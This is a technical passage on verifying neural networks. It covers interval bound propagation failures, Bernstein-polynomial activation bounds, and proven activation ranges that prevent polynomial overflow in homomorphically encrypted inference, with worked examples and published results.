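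If an infinite bound becomes finite but huge in the larger format, the cause was overflow. As the recursion showed, the larger format usually postpones overflow by only a few layers, so switching to it helps diagnose the problem but does not fix it. If a NaN remains at the same place and all the values before it are moderate, division by zero is more likely than overflow.

A finite bound should agree to several digits when computed in 32 and 64 bits. If it is positive in 32 bits but negative in 64, the certificate should be discarded. Agreement is reassuring but isn't proof, because both calculations round. Murray shows how to turn such a comparison into a proof for a single input. The error in the 32-bit activations is at most their distance from the 64-bit activations plus a proven bound on the 64-bit error.

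### Shrinking ε towards zero

At ε = 0 the box contains a single point, so in exact arithmetic the lower and upper bounds should both equal the network's output. *Verified SHAP* (2026) states this property for the bound propagation methods it uses, including IBP. The property gives a simple test of the code, because it must hold even for a method whose bounds blow up at ε = 0.1.

For the small squaring network, the margin at the centre of the box is 1, and the unmerged IBP calculation gives:

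| ε | IBP bound | Distance from the true output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.001 | 0.916 | 0.084 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9916 | 0.0084 |

The distance shrinks in proportion to ε, as it should. If the bounds instead converge to a different number, the certifier and the network are computing different functions. Typical causes are a missing bias, different image normalization, or stored ranges from another version of the network.

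In 32-bit arithmetic, reducing ε much below 10⁻⁶ is of little use. Neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding eliminates a box much smaller than that. With outward rounding, a small width remains even at ε = 0.

This test can miss errors that only affect wide intervals. For example, a program that wrongly applies the endpoint rule to y² still gives the exact answer for any single point. The comparison with sampled values would catch this error. The bounds should also never tighten when ε increases on the same network.

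Bounding the same output with a second method provides another check. Two sound intervals must overlap because both contain the true range, so if they don't, at least one program has a defect. The auto_LiRPA documentation includes a short script that bounds a small convolutional network with IBP, CROWN and two variants of CROWN, with a warning that IBP is usually very loose on that network. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a separate implementation. Comparing results with it can help find errors shared by all the methods in one library.

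### Checking the fitted ranges

The final check is to count how many actual activation inputs in each layer fall outside the range on which the polynomial was defined or fitted, using both the test images and the attacked images. Repeating the count for the computed intervals completes the check.

If only the computed intervals leave the range, the bounds in earlier layers are too loose. If actual values also leave it, the polynomial itself may grow there, and a tighter bounding method cannot remove that growth.

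In a Bernstein network, actual values should stay inside the stored ranges for every input in the domain. If they don't, the ranges may be out of date. Khedr and Shoukry's training procedure, as written, stores the ranges during the forward pass and then updates the weights, so the final ranges are computed from the weights before the last update. The difference is probably small, and the released code may handle it, but it is easy to check. Recomputing the ranges changes the activation functions slightly, so the test accuracy has to be measured again.

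### From symptom to cause

The results of these tests usually point to one of three causes:

| Symptom | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The bound is infinite in 32 bits and huge in 64, but attacked values stay small | Loose bound |
| Rises in log-width grow by a factor near n, but attacked ranges do not | Loose bound |
| Computed intervals leave the fitted range, but real values do not | Loose bound |
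| Attacked values grow from layer to layer along with the bounds | Diverging network |
| Real values leave the fitted range and grow in later layers | Diverging network |
| The unperturbed image already overflows | Diverging network |
| NaN appears after moderate values and remains in 64 bits | Code defect, often a zero-length range |
| A sampled value lies outside the limits by more than rounding error | Code defect |
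| The bounds do not close on the output as ε shrinks | Code defect |
| The bound tightens as ε grows on a fixed network | Code defect |

Bounds can fail for more than one reason in the same network. A network that diverges on a few inputs can also have loose bounds on all the others, so it helps to repeat the tests on several images, including one whose bound is close to the median.

### Reporting non-finite bounds

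A report should count the images with bounds of −∞, +∞ and NaN, and keep all of them in the denominator of the certified accuracy. Because the mean and median differ enormously on MNIST, it should also give the median and a few other quantiles, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles.

For example, suppose nine images have these lower bounds on the margin: 1.2, 0.4, −3, −20, −5,000, −10⁹, −10²⁴, −∞ and NaN. If we treat NaN as −∞, two images are certified, two have non-finite bounds, and the median is −5,000. The plain mean is NaN. Dropping the two non-finite values gives a mean of about −1.4 × 10²³, which is not close to any image's bound and leaves out both failures. The faulty test "not (bound ≤ 0)" would count three certified images instead of two.

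Many quantile functions interpolate between neighbouring values, and if both are −∞, subtracting one from the other gives NaN. Taking the lower value instead of interpolating avoids this.

Readers also need to know the number format, the rounding method, and whether the bounds cover the exact network or its floating-point implementation. If they cover the implementation, the report should also give the hardware, software library and batch size. If the results cover several values of ε, the report should state whether they all come from the same trained network.

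## Bounding an activation by its Bernstein coefficients

When a bound is huge because the intervals are loose, not because the network diverges, a tighter rule for the activations can remove most of the excess. For a Bernstein activation, this rule simply uses the smallest and largest coefficients as the lower and upper limits.

### The enclosure property

On [l, u], a Bernstein activation is a weighted average of its coefficients, and an average cannot lie outside the values being averaged. This gives the enclosure property:

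min c ≤ σ(x) ≤ max c, for every x in [l, u].

The proof uses the same two properties of the basis functions C(n, k) tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ as before. The functions are never negative on [l, u], where t runs from 0 to 1, and they add up to (t + (1 − t))ⁿ = 1 by the binomial theorem. Outside [l, u] some of them are negative, so the proof fails there.

At x = l every basis function except b₀ is zero, so σ(l) = c₀, and similarly σ(u) = cₙ. A bound is therefore exact whenever it comes from the first or last coefficient. Albool and Shoukry also test for monotonicity. The derivative of σ is itself a Bernstein polynomial, with coefficients n(cₖ₊₁ − cₖ)/(u − l). If the coefficients cₖ never decrease as k increases, the derivative is never negative and the exact range is [c₀, cₙ].

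The inner coefficients are usually not values of the polynomial, so they can make the enclosure loose. On [−1, 1], y² has coefficients (1, −1, 1), which give the enclosure [−1, 1], no better than the product rule. Splitting the interval at zero gives coefficients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and both sets give the exact range, [0, 1].

For a polynomial in power form on [0, 1], the Bernstein coefficient cₖ is the sum of aᵢ C(k, i)/C(n, i) over i = 0, …, k. The cubic x³ + x² − x + 1 has coefficients 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2 in Bernstein form, so the enclosure is [0.667, 2], close to the true range of [0.815, 2].

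### Subdivision by de Casteljau's algorithm

The stored coefficients describe the activation on its whole stored range, but certifying one image involves a narrower interval. De Casteljau's algorithm computes the coefficients for a part of the range. To cut [l, u] at a point α, set τ = (α − l)/(u − l) and replace each pair of neighbouring values a and b with (1 − τ)a + τb. Repeating this until one value remains gives a triangle of numbers. For the cubic on [0, 1], cut at 0.6, the triangle is:

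| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0.667, 0.667, 2 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.667, 1.467 |
| 2 | 0.72, 1.147 |
| 3 | 0.976 |

The coefficients on [0, 0.6] are the first values in each row, from top to bottom: 1, 0.8, 0.72 and 0.976. The coefficients on [0.6, 1] are the last values in each row, from bottom to top: 0.976, 1.147, 1.467 and 2.

A second cut at 0.8, the midpoint of [0.6, 1], uses τ = 0.5. The coefficients on the left part, [0.6, 0.8], are 0.976, 1.0613, 1.184 and 1.352. Because they increase, the exact range there is [0.976, 1.352]. Term-by-term evaluation gave an interval about twice as wide. Khedr and Shoukry print the four coefficients in reverse order, but the first must equal f(0.6) = 0.976.

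One cut takes n(n + 1)/2 interpolations, which grows as O(n²), from 21 at degree 6 to 325 at degree 25. The degree-6 MNIST network has 24,032 activation neurons, so two cuts per neuron take about a million interpolations per image.

The enclosure isn't always this good. On [−1, 1] the cubic's coefficients are 2, 2, −2/3 and 2, so the enclosure is more than twice as wide as the true range. On very short intervals centred on the minimum at x = 1/3, it is still about a third wider than the true range, while the mean-value form was about four times as wide as the range.

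### Bern-IBP step by step

Bern-IBP divides the work between training and certification. During training, Khedr and Shoukry store the range [l, u] of every activation neuron, which they obtain by propagating the limits of the whole input domain with [min c, max c] as each activation's output interval. To certify a prediction, they start from the small box around the image:

1. Apply the interval rule to the affine or convolutional layer. This gives each activation neuron a narrower input interval.
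2. Cut the neuron's stored range twice to get the coefficients on that interval.
3. Pass the smallest and largest new coefficients on, and repeat up to the output.

Verifying a property over the entire domain doesn't require these steps. If the network ends in a Bernstein activation, the smallest coefficient of that activation is a lower bound on the network's output for every input in the domain.

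Khedr and Shoukry report that computing the ranges adds 0.2 to 5 times the normal training time, depending on the degree and the size of the network. Taken literally, this means training takes 1.2 to 6 times as long. For their larger architectures, the time per epoch grew roughly linearly with the degree.

### Why the widening stops compounding

In the growth recursion, an activation turned a wide input interval into a far wider output interval. Bern-IBP limits the output interval. Suppose a neuron's input interval lies inside its stored range. De Casteljau's algorithm only averages coefficients, so every new coefficient lies between min c and max c, and so does the output interval. The next layer's stored range was computed from these limits, so that layer's input interval also lies inside its stored range. By induction, if the condition holds at the first layer, it holds at every layer.

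Let G be the largest row sum of absolute weights in the layer after an activation, and max|c| the largest coefficient magnitude among the neurons feeding it. Apart from the bias, every value that this layer computes, and every limit that Bern-IBP computes for it, has magnitude at most

G · max|c|.

The degree, ε and the widths of earlier intervals do not appear in this limit. With G = 18 in the output layer and coefficients no larger than 1, every score stays within 18 of its bias at any depth. In the MNIST experiment, the lowest Bern-IBP bound on the margin across all images and all twenty settings was −137.07.

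The stored ranges don't compound with depth either. A range's width depends on the weights just before it and the coefficients of the previous activation, but not on the width of that activation's range. A stored range can still be much wider than the values that occur in practice. For a first-layer neuron with Gaussian weights and 784 uniformly random pixels, a formula from Albool and Shoukry gives a range about 77 times as wide as the standard deviation of the neuron's values, so nearly all of the values fall in the middle tenth of the range. Pixels in photographs are correlated, so the fraction will differ for them.

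The activation can therefore curve only slightly. On a tenth of its range, a degree-6 activation deviates from a straight line by at most 0.15 max|c|. Training can compensate with larger coefficients, but these widen the stored range of the next layer, which may then need larger coefficients too. The learned parameters of a deep network could thus make its ranges very wide, even though the bounding method itself does not widen them with depth.

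### Surrogates of a water tank and an engine

Bernstein networks have also served as stand-ins for physical systems. In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) look for sequences of decisions in control software that drive a physical system into an unsafe state. They train a Bernstein network on simulations of the system and connect it to a second one that scores trajectories for safety. If the smallest possible score for a set of trajectories is positive, they can discard the whole set without simulating it.

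To test the bounds, they compared the volume of the computed output box with the volume of the box around about ten million sampled outputs. For the ReLU networks they used α-CROWN, a refined version of CROWN. A ratio of 1 would be a perfect match:

| System | Hidden layers | ReLU | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 3 × 128 | 4.2 | 1.9 (degree 3) |
| Water tank | 4 × 1,024 | 220 | 2.5 (degree 4) |
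| Engine | 3 × 256 | 3.9 | 2.4 (degree 3) |
| Engine | 4 × 2,048 | 8,472 | 7.7 (degree 4) |
| Engine | 4 × 2,048 | 8,472 | 17.9 (degree 8) |
| Engine | 5 × 2,048 | 18,701 | 20.0 (degree 8) |

The last Bernstein network can reach a total degree of 32,768, yet its box has only 20 times the sampled volume. The engine has two outputs, so this is a factor of about 4.5 per side. The text of *RampoNN* gives the excess for this network as about 19%, but the volumes in its table imply about 1,900%.

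The ratios in the comparison with ReLU probably reflect modelling errors as well as loose bounds, because Tsujio and colleagues seem to have sampled each system rather than each network. The published volumes and percentages imply the same sampled volume for every network of a given system. On the water tank, the ReLU networks' errors were at least 24 times as large, but modelling error alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 18,701.

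In the search, the ReLU version could discard almost nothing and reached the three-hour limit. The Bernstein version found the most violations of the methods tested. On a corrected engine controller, it finished in 17 minutes without finding any violations. Its guarantees depend on a limit that Tsujio and colleagues assume for the difference between the surrogate and the real system.

### Intervals outside the stored range

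The nesting argument holds only if the input box lies inside the original domain and the weights are the ones that produced the stored ranges. If either condition fails, an interval can extend beyond [l, u]. De Casteljau's formula still gives the polynomial's correct coefficients on the larger interval, so the bound remains sound as long as the network evaluates the same polynomial there. But the coefficients can then grow as fast as the polynomial itself, up to max|c| (1 + 2R)ⁿ for an overshoot of R range lengths at each end, and the doubly exponential recursion returns. If every first-layer neuron of a degree-6 network overshoots by a tenth of its range length at each end, the worst-case limits after the first three activation layers are about 3, 709 and 1.3 × 10¹⁷ times max|c|.

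A box that extends below pixel value 0 or above 1 can start the blow-up. Clipping the box to [0, 1] removes the problem. Without clipping, nearly every MNIST box extends below 0 because the images are mostly black, but a neuron's interval can still stay inside its range. For a 3 × 3 convolution over a black patch at ε = 0.1, the interval leaves the range only if the positive or the negative weights make up less than a tenth of the total absolute weight.

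Fine-tuning, pruning and rounding the weights to fewer bits all invalidate the stored ranges, which then have to be recomputed before certification.

Some Bernstein networks use fixed ranges instead of propagated ones. Albool and Shoukry gave every neuron in their image classifiers the range [−5, 5] and added a training penalty for leaving it. The penalty applies only to training images, so it can't guarantee that the inputs in a test box stay inside the range. For their degree-9 activations, a computed interval of [−15, 15] would raise the limit to 3⁹ = 19,683 times max|c|. If the narrower interval is a single point, they set every coefficient to the activation's value there, which avoids a division by zero that Khedr and Shoukry's pseudocode doesn't address.

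### Parallel lines instead of a flat interval

Exact activation ranges are not always enough for certification. On [a, b], the function y² has coefficients a², ab and b². In the small squaring network at ε = 0.05, both hidden neurons have positive intervals, so their coefficients increase from a² to b² and the enclosures are exact. Plain IBP already computes these ranges, and Bern-IBP also treats the two neurons as independent, so it returns the same negative margin bounds.

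In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry use the coefficients to enclose each activation between two parallel lines, which preserve some of its dependence on the input. Take any slope s and the evenly spaced points ξₖ = a + (b − a)k/n, and define the offsets

eₖ = cₖ − sξₖ.

Then sx + min e ≤ σ(x) ≤ sx + max e on [a, b]. This holds because the linear function sx has Bernstein coefficients sξₖ, so σ(x) − sx has coefficients eₖ and, by the enclosure property, lies between min e and max e.

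Albool and Shoukry choose the slope of the line through the two endpoints. For the cubic on [0.6, 0.8], that slope is 1.88 and the two lines are 0.043 apart, whereas the flat interval is 0.376 high. They then split the interval in half, compute the offsets on each half with the same slope, and keep the smallest and largest. This reduces the distance to 0.0313, compared with a minimum of 0.0310 for that slope. They prove that the distance is at most proportional to the square of the interval's width, so halving the width makes the band about four times thinner.

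The same lines certify the squaring network. With h₁ in [1.85, 2.15] and h₂ in [1.8, 2.2],

h₁² ≥ 4h₁ − 4.0225 and h₂² ≤ 4h₂ − 3.96.

The margin h₁² − h₂² + 1 is therefore at least 4(h₁ − h₂) + 0.9375. Substituting the inputs gives h₁ − h₂ = −2x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is at least −0.15 on the box. The margin is then at least 0.3375, which proves robustness. Cutting each interval in half raises the bound to 0.36. Most of the improvement comes from subtracting h₂ from h₁ before bounding, which lets their shared dependence on x₁ and x₂ cancel.

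For deeper networks, Albool and Shoukry substitute the lines backwards from the output to the input, as CROWN does. For each input, the final upper and lower bounds have the same slope. The gap between them is the sum, over all neurons, of each neuron's band height times the magnitude of the factor that multiplies it on the way to the output. The algorithm uses these contributions to select which neuron or input to split next. The factors are products of weights and slopes, so they can still grow with depth.

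### What BernBRS certified

Albool and Shoukry first checked the algorithm in 859 runs on random two-input networks with degrees up to 15. None of the sampled points contradicted a certificate. They then turned to image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. For each box, they chose as the target all inputs whose margin exceeded its median over the box, so about half of the box qualified. The table gives the share of the qualifying inputs that they certified at ε = 8/255, averaged over three test images:

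| Images | Hidden layers | Increasing activations | Trained with interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 × 100 | 63% | 70% |
| MNIST | 4 × 500 | 48% | 14% |
| Traffic signs | 4 × 100 | 43% | 16% |
| Traffic signs | 4 × 500 | 37% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 100 | 65% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 500 | 48% | 2% |

The adapted CROWN baseline certified nothing in any of these settings. In the networks with increasing activations, the coefficients increase by construction, so the enclosure is exact on any interval inside [−5, 5]. This exactness probably helps in the wider networks, though the networks with increasing activations also differ from the others in their weights and training. These percentages are not certified accuracies, because a network can classify an input correctly with a margin below the median.

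Albool and Shoukry's two larger demonstrations use surrogates. In the first, they trained a Bernstein controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated legged robot with 17 state variables. They then replaced the simulator with a linear approximation along a recorded path, merged up to 20 time steps into a single 40-layer network, and computed which starting states lead to a fall. The certificates hold only for the linear approximation. Its state variables reached a million in some runs, so at least some of its predictions are probably far from anything the simulated robot would do.

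The second surrogate is a Bernstein network trained to imitate the last block and classifier of TinyBERT, a small language model, when labeling sentences as positive or negative. It agreed with TinyBERT on 99.2% of the development sentences. For 43 sentences, Albool and Shoukry let the numbers representing one word vary within a box, and found 6,321 other words inside these boxes. They proved that the surrogate's answer does not change for 6,320 of them. TinyBERT's own answer did not change for any of the 6,321, but that result comes from testing each word and proves nothing about other inputs.

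## Polynomials fitted to a range, and proofs that no input leaves it

Bernstein coefficients can tighten a loose bound, but they cannot help when the network's actual values blow up, which can happen when an activation receives an input outside its fitted range. The remedy is to design the network so that every activation's input stays within its fitted range for all allowed network inputs, and to prove that it does.

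### Why encrypted networks need fitted ranges

The problem matters most in encrypted inference, where designers replace each activation with a polynomial because CKKS cannot compute the original function. They usually start from a trained network with ReLU or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. No polynomial can stay close to either function over the whole number line, because the polynomial's highest power eventually dominates. Designers therefore choose a range and fit the polynomial there.

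Fitting a polynomial to a wider range is safer but less accurate. For ReLU on [−r, r], the smallest error that a polynomial of a given degree can achieve is proportional to r, so doubling the range doubles that error. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) treats the choice of interval as an optimization problem.

Nobody knows in advance which inputs an activation deep inside a network will receive. *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) describes a typical way to estimate their range. The designer runs the network on held-back training data, records the smallest and largest inputs in each layer, and fits one polynomial per layer to that range. Some designers double the sampled ranges as a precaution. Others use one fixed range throughout, such as the [−7, 7] chosen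 in *PRISM* (2025) to cover both common and rare values.

Sampling needs only ordinary forward passes, and it gives narrow ranges, which keep the polynomials accurate. But it cannot rule out that some unsampled input leaves the range.

### How one activation can corrupt the whole output

*PRISM* replaces softplus, the function log(1 + eˣ), with a polynomial of degree 4. Its coefficients, rounded, give

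π(x) = −0.000685x⁴ + 0.0887x² + 0.5x + 0.738.

At x = 7, the edge of the range, π gives 6.94 and softplus gives 7.00. At x = 14, π gives −1.2 instead of 14, and at x = 20 it gives −63 instead of 20. If three more activations follow the one at x = 20, connected by weights of 1, the values become about −10,700, −9 × 10¹² and −4 × 10⁴⁸, whereas with softplus they would stay near 20.

Higher-degree polynomials are more accurate inside the range but can grow much faster outside it. A polynomial of degree 119 that stays between −1 and 1 on its fitted range can reach about 10¹⁰ at a point 1% of the range's length beyond the edge.

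CKKS stores numbers as integers modulo a large number Q, so a value whose magnitude reaches Q/2 wraps around to an unrelated one instead of becoming an infinity that would signal the overflow. CKKS also packs many values into a single plaintext polynomial, and each coefficient depends on all the values, so one huge activation can corrupt every value packed with it. The server sees only encrypted data, so nobody can notice the failure until the client decrypts the result.

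In a 2026 paper on this failure in encrypted networks, Kern and colleagues distinguish polynomial overflow, in which an activation's input leaves its fitted range, from plaintext overflow, in which a stored number exceeds the limit of Q/2. A small polynomial overflow may do no harm, because Q can leave some room. But when they tested a subset of the MNIST inputs that caused polynomial overflows, every input tested led to arithmetic errors in the encrypted computation.

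### Overflows with sampled ranges

Kern and colleagues built GELU networks with sampled ranges to assess credit applications (HELOC), recognize handwritten digits, and classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They first counted polynomial overflows on data not used to set the ranges. Then they searched automatically for mild distortions of the same inputs that push an activation out of range. For images, these distortions combined rotation, shifting and pixel noise, and the results still looked realistic.

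| Network | Test data | Overflows, undistorted | Overflows, after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Second half of HELOC | 0% | 0.05% |
| MNIST | USPS digits | 5.18% | 12.30% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 46.70% |

The MNIST row shows that overflow doesn't require an attacker. USPS is another collection of handwritten digits in the same format, and a user might reasonably submit its images to a digit classifier. About one in twenty of them overflowed without any distortion. None of the undistorted CIFAR-10.1 images overflowed, probably because they resemble the original CIFAR-10 test set more closely than USPS resembles MNIST.

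The search may miss some overflows, so its results are lower limits. If 46.7% of the distorted images produce unreadable outputs, the encrypted network can classify at most 53.3% of them correctly, although it reached 77.28% on the ordinary test set.

Size seems to matter, since the smaller CIFAR-10 network overflowed on only one distorted image in a thousand. Kern and colleagues call the more vulnerable network deeper, but their table lists the same number of layers for both, and the vulnerable network has almost twice as many neurons. With only two networks, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from size and how much from training.

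### Building the network from proven ranges

Kern and colleagues avoid overflows by computing proven ranges and fitting the polynomials to them. They start from a trained network with activation σ, which may be ReLU or GELU, and a set of allowed inputs, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then work through the network once, from input to output:

1. Compute an interval [l, u] for each neuron that contains the activation's input for every allowed network input.
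2. Fit a polynomial π to σ on [l, u] with the Remez algorithm.
3. Compute a number ε such that |π(y) − σ(y)| ≤ ε everywhere on [l, u].
4. When calculating ranges for later layers, represent the activation as σ(y) + δ, where δ can be any number in [−ε, ε]. Then return to step 1 for the next layer.

The Remez algorithm finds the polynomial with the smallest possible maximum error. It chooses n + 2 points for a polynomial of degree n, solves for the polynomial whose errors there have equal size and alternating signs, moves the points to where the error is largest, and repeats. For ReLU on [−1, 1] and degree 2, the answer is

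π(y) = y²/2 + y/2 + 1/16.

The polynomial's largest error is 1/16, which it reaches with alternating signs at −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. According to Kern and colleagues, Remez polynomials are roughly twice as accurate as those from standard Chebyshev interpolation, which makes the polynomial agree with σ at a fixed set of points.

In step 3, ReLU is easy because it consists of two straight lines. The error is π(y) for negative y and π(y) − y for positive y, so its extremes lie at the ends of the two pieces or where a derivative is zero. For GELU, Kern and colleagues first enclose the function to within 10⁻¹⁰ using six polynomials of degree 15 and a straight line at each end. They check this enclosure with interval arithmetic, compare π with each piece, and add 10⁻¹⁰ to the largest difference. Building the enclosure takes a lot of work, but they do it only once for GELU and reuse it for every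 neuron.

*Certified Private Inference on Neural Networks via Lipschitz-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Manino, Magri and colleagues, 2023) had already used the substitution in step 4. With this substitution, the verifier never has to propagate an interval through a polynomial, so Kern and colleagues can compute the ranges with α-CROWN, which handles ReLU and GELU well but not high-degree polynomials.

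### Why the ranges do not compound

For the degree-2 example, the substitution gives the exact range of π. If y is in [−1, 1], ReLU(y) is in [0, 1], and adding δ gives [−1/16, 17/16]. Term-by-term evaluation with the even-power rule gives a lower limit of −7/16 instead.

The difference becomes enormous at high degree. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 119 stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1], but bounding each power of x separately gives limits of about ±1.8 × 10⁴⁵. The bounds for a single activation would then overflow 32-bit arithmetic.

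With the substitution, the polynomial only adds ε at each end of the interval. Because ReLU(y) = (y + |y|)/2, a classical result on approximating |y| gives the best possible error on [−r, r] as about 0.14r/n for large n. At degree 119 and r = 10, this is about 0.012, so the verifier passes on [−0.012, 10.012]. If the absolute weights in the next layer add up to at most G, the radius after that layer, apart from the bias, is at most

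G(r + ε) ≈ G(1 + 0.14/n) r.

Under the power law for polynomial activations, each layer raised the radius to the power n. Here, the polynomial increases the radius by about a tenth of a percent per layer, and the rest of the growth is the same as in an ordinary ReLU network. The ranges can still grow exponentially with depth, but not doubly exponentially.

Kern and colleagues prove by induction on the layers that a network built this way has no polynomial overflows. The first layer's ranges hold because nothing before it has changed. If every input to a layer's activations stays within the proven ranges, each polynomial is within ε of σ, so its output equals σ(y) + δ for some allowed δ. The verifier computed the next layer's ranges to cover every such δ, so those hold too.

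The same argument can be used to check a network whose polynomials already exist, if each one approximates a function like ReLU or GELU with a known error. The proof succeeds if every computed interval lies inside the range its polynomial was fitted to. The argument doesn't readily apply to the Bernstein networks of Khedr and Shoukry, because their polynomials were learned directly in training and don't approximate any simpler function.

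### What the proof assumes

The theorem covers only the inputs in the chosen set. A server that receives encrypted images cannot read or clip the pixel values, so the client has to make sure they are between 0 and 1.

It also requires a correct ε for every neuron. Kern and colleagues find the points where the error is largest by computing the roots of its derivative as eigenvalues of a matrix, and they assume that the computed eigenvalues are correct. A slightly misplaced root barely changes ε because the error function is flat there, but a missing root could make ε too small and invalidate the proof. For ReLU, the two error pieces are polynomials, so their Bernstein coefficients would give a sound bound on the error without root-finding. At degree 119, though, converting a polynomial to Bernstein form would probably require more than 64-bit precision.

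The verifier's ranges must also be valid. α-CROWN runs in floating-point arithmetic, so the rounding problems that Jia and Rinard, among others, found could in principle affect these ranges.

Finally, the theorem covers the polynomial network in exact arithmetic, but CKKS adds a small amount of noise. Kern and colleagues don't include this noise in the proven ranges. They measured its effect on sample data and found maximum errors of about 10⁻⁷ in the MNIST outputs and 10⁻⁴ in the CIFAR-10 outputs. Noise that small should push a value only slightly outside its range, where the polynomial has not yet grown much.

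### Accuracy after certification

Kern and colleagues rebuilt the four networks with certified ranges, and none overflowed on the undistorted data or after the search. Accuracy on HELOC and MNIST was the same as with sampled ranges. Accuracy fell from 69.54% to 69.50% for the smaller CIFAR-10 network and from 77.28% to 75.13% for the larger one.

The larger network loses accuracy because its proven ranges are much wider than the sampled ones, which makes the polynomials less accurate. Raising the degree from 119 to 247 makes up for most of this loss, increasing the network's accuracy from 65.20% to 75.13%. The number of successive multiplications grows only logarithmically with the degree, so this change requires just one more per activation. It raised the network's encrypted running time from 167 to 191 seconds.

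### Bounds on the output error

Kern and colleagues compute a bound E on the largest difference between corresponding outputs of the polynomial network f_π and the original network f, because accuracy on test images does not prove that the two networks stay close on every allowed input.

Kern and colleagues follow the difference Δ between the two networks from layer to layer. Bounding each network separately and subtracting would give a useless result, because it would treat their outputs as independent. Both networks have the same weights, so an affine layer turns Δ into WΔ and the biases cancel. At a ReLU activation, the difference can grow by at most the polynomial's error, ε. For GELU, whose slope can slightly exceed 1, the method encloses the new difference between two parallel lines. The calculation uses zonotopes, which are sets that represent linear dependence between neurons.

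The table gives the proven error bounds, along with the accuracy of the GELU networks before and after the replacement:

| Network | Degree | E, ReLU | E, GELU | GELU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 119 | 2.93 | 0.0003 | 98.93% → 98.93% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 119 | 9.34 | 0.046 | 98.94% → 98.93% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 119 | 102.47 | 26.98 | 69.56% → 68.70% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 247 | 49.08 | 0.93 | 69.56% → 69.50% |
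| CIFAR-10, larger | 119 | 232.48 | 85.58 | 77.28% → 65.20% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 247 | 111.40 | 18.64 | 77.28% → 75.13% |

GELU gives far smaller bounds than ReLU because it is smooth. The approximation error for ReLU falls only in inverse proportion to the polynomial's degree, since no polynomial can reproduce its kink. Going from degree 119 to 247 should therefore divide the error by about 2.08, and both ReLU bounds on CIFAR-10 fall by a factor of about 2.09. For GELU, the error eventually falls faster than exponentially with the degree, and the bound for the smaller CIFAR-10 network falls by a factor of 29.

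GELU's advantage shrinks on wide ranges. On [−100, 100], GELU's curved part takes up only a few percent of the interval, so at moderate degrees it is almost as hard to approximate as ReLU. This would explain why the bound for the larger CIFAR-10 network falls by a factor of only 4.6.

These bounds also carry robustness certificates over from f to f_π. Each score changes by at most E, so the gap between two scores changes by at most 2E. If a verifier proves a margin of at least M for f on some box, then f_π has a margin of at least M − 2E there. Kern and colleagues evaluate accuracy and output error, not robustness, but their bounds show where this would work. The guaranteed margin would fall by only about 0.0006 for the four-layer GELU network on MNIST. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, it would fall by 37.28 even at degree 247, more than the whole spread of the network's scores on sample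 data, from −14.7 to 20.3. That network's bound guarantees that no overflow occurs but gives almost no information about individual predictions.

### A separate polynomial for each neuron

Encrypted networks normally use one polynomial for a whole layer, so it has to cover the widest range of any neuron in that layer. Kern and colleagues fit a separate polynomial to each neuron's range. This makes the proven error at least 18 times smaller for a four-layer MNIST network at degree 100, and at least 4.7 times smaller at high degrees for a convolutional network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts.

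The separate polynomials add almost nothing to the encrypted running time. CKKS stores the values of many neurons in one ciphertext and operates on all of them at once, so the program only has to supply an array of coefficients where it previously used a single number. The polynomials in a layer must all have the same degree. Fitting them beforehand takes more work, because the Remez algorithm has to run once per neuron instead of once per layer.

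Sampled ranges still give a smaller error on ordinary data than proven ranges if the activation and degree stay the same. But the choice of activation can matter more than the choice of range. At degrees up to 40, GELU with proven ranges matched or beat ReLU with sampled ranges on both networks.

### LiGAR and ZonoPoly

Manino and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite direction. Their method, LiGAR, starts with a maximum output error E that the user will accept, and divides it among the neurons so that the total of the polynomial degrees is as small as possible. For each ReLU, it estimates a Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, which here limits how fast the output can change as that neuron's error εᵢ changes. The output error is then at most the sum of Lᵢεᵢ. The required degree is roughly Cᵢ/εᵢ, where Cᵢ depends on the neuron's input range. Minimizing the total degree gives

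εᵢ = E · √(Cᵢ/Lᵢ) / (the sum over j of √(CⱼLⱼ)),

as long as no εᵢ reaches the limit described next. A neuron with 100 times the influence on the output therefore gets a tenth of the error allowance.

The ranges and Lipschitz constants depend on how large the errors may be, so LiGAR calculates them from an assumed limit on the errors. It starts with a generous limit, solves for the errors, tightens the limit, and repeats. On an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, it converged after 20 to 30 rounds. Kern and colleagues avoid the loop because they fit each polynomial, and so know ε, before computing the next layer's ranges.

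LiGAR's guarantee covers much less of the input space. Manino and colleagues applied it to boxes around 1,000 training images, whereas Kern and colleagues cover every image with valid pixel values. Even so, the computed ranges grew by orders of magnitude across the layers as the boxes became larger. Repeating the loop can reduce the growth caused by the polynomial errors but not by the size of the boxes.

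Wide ranges also reduce the number of ReLUs that need no polynomial. If a neuron's input never changes sign, its ReLU is either zero or the identity. On the 1,000 images themselves, 568 of the 1,536 neurons met this condition. Only 24 met it for boxes extending 0.01 in each direction, and none did for boxes extending 0.1.

The guarantees were very conservative. With E = 0.01, the largest output error on the test images ranged from 5.67 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.26 × 10⁻⁴, depending on the box size. The highest of these is only about 14 times smaller than the guarantee, although Manino and colleagues describe the observed errors as at least two orders of magnitude below it. They consider this conservatism a major obstacle to using worst-case methods for private inference.

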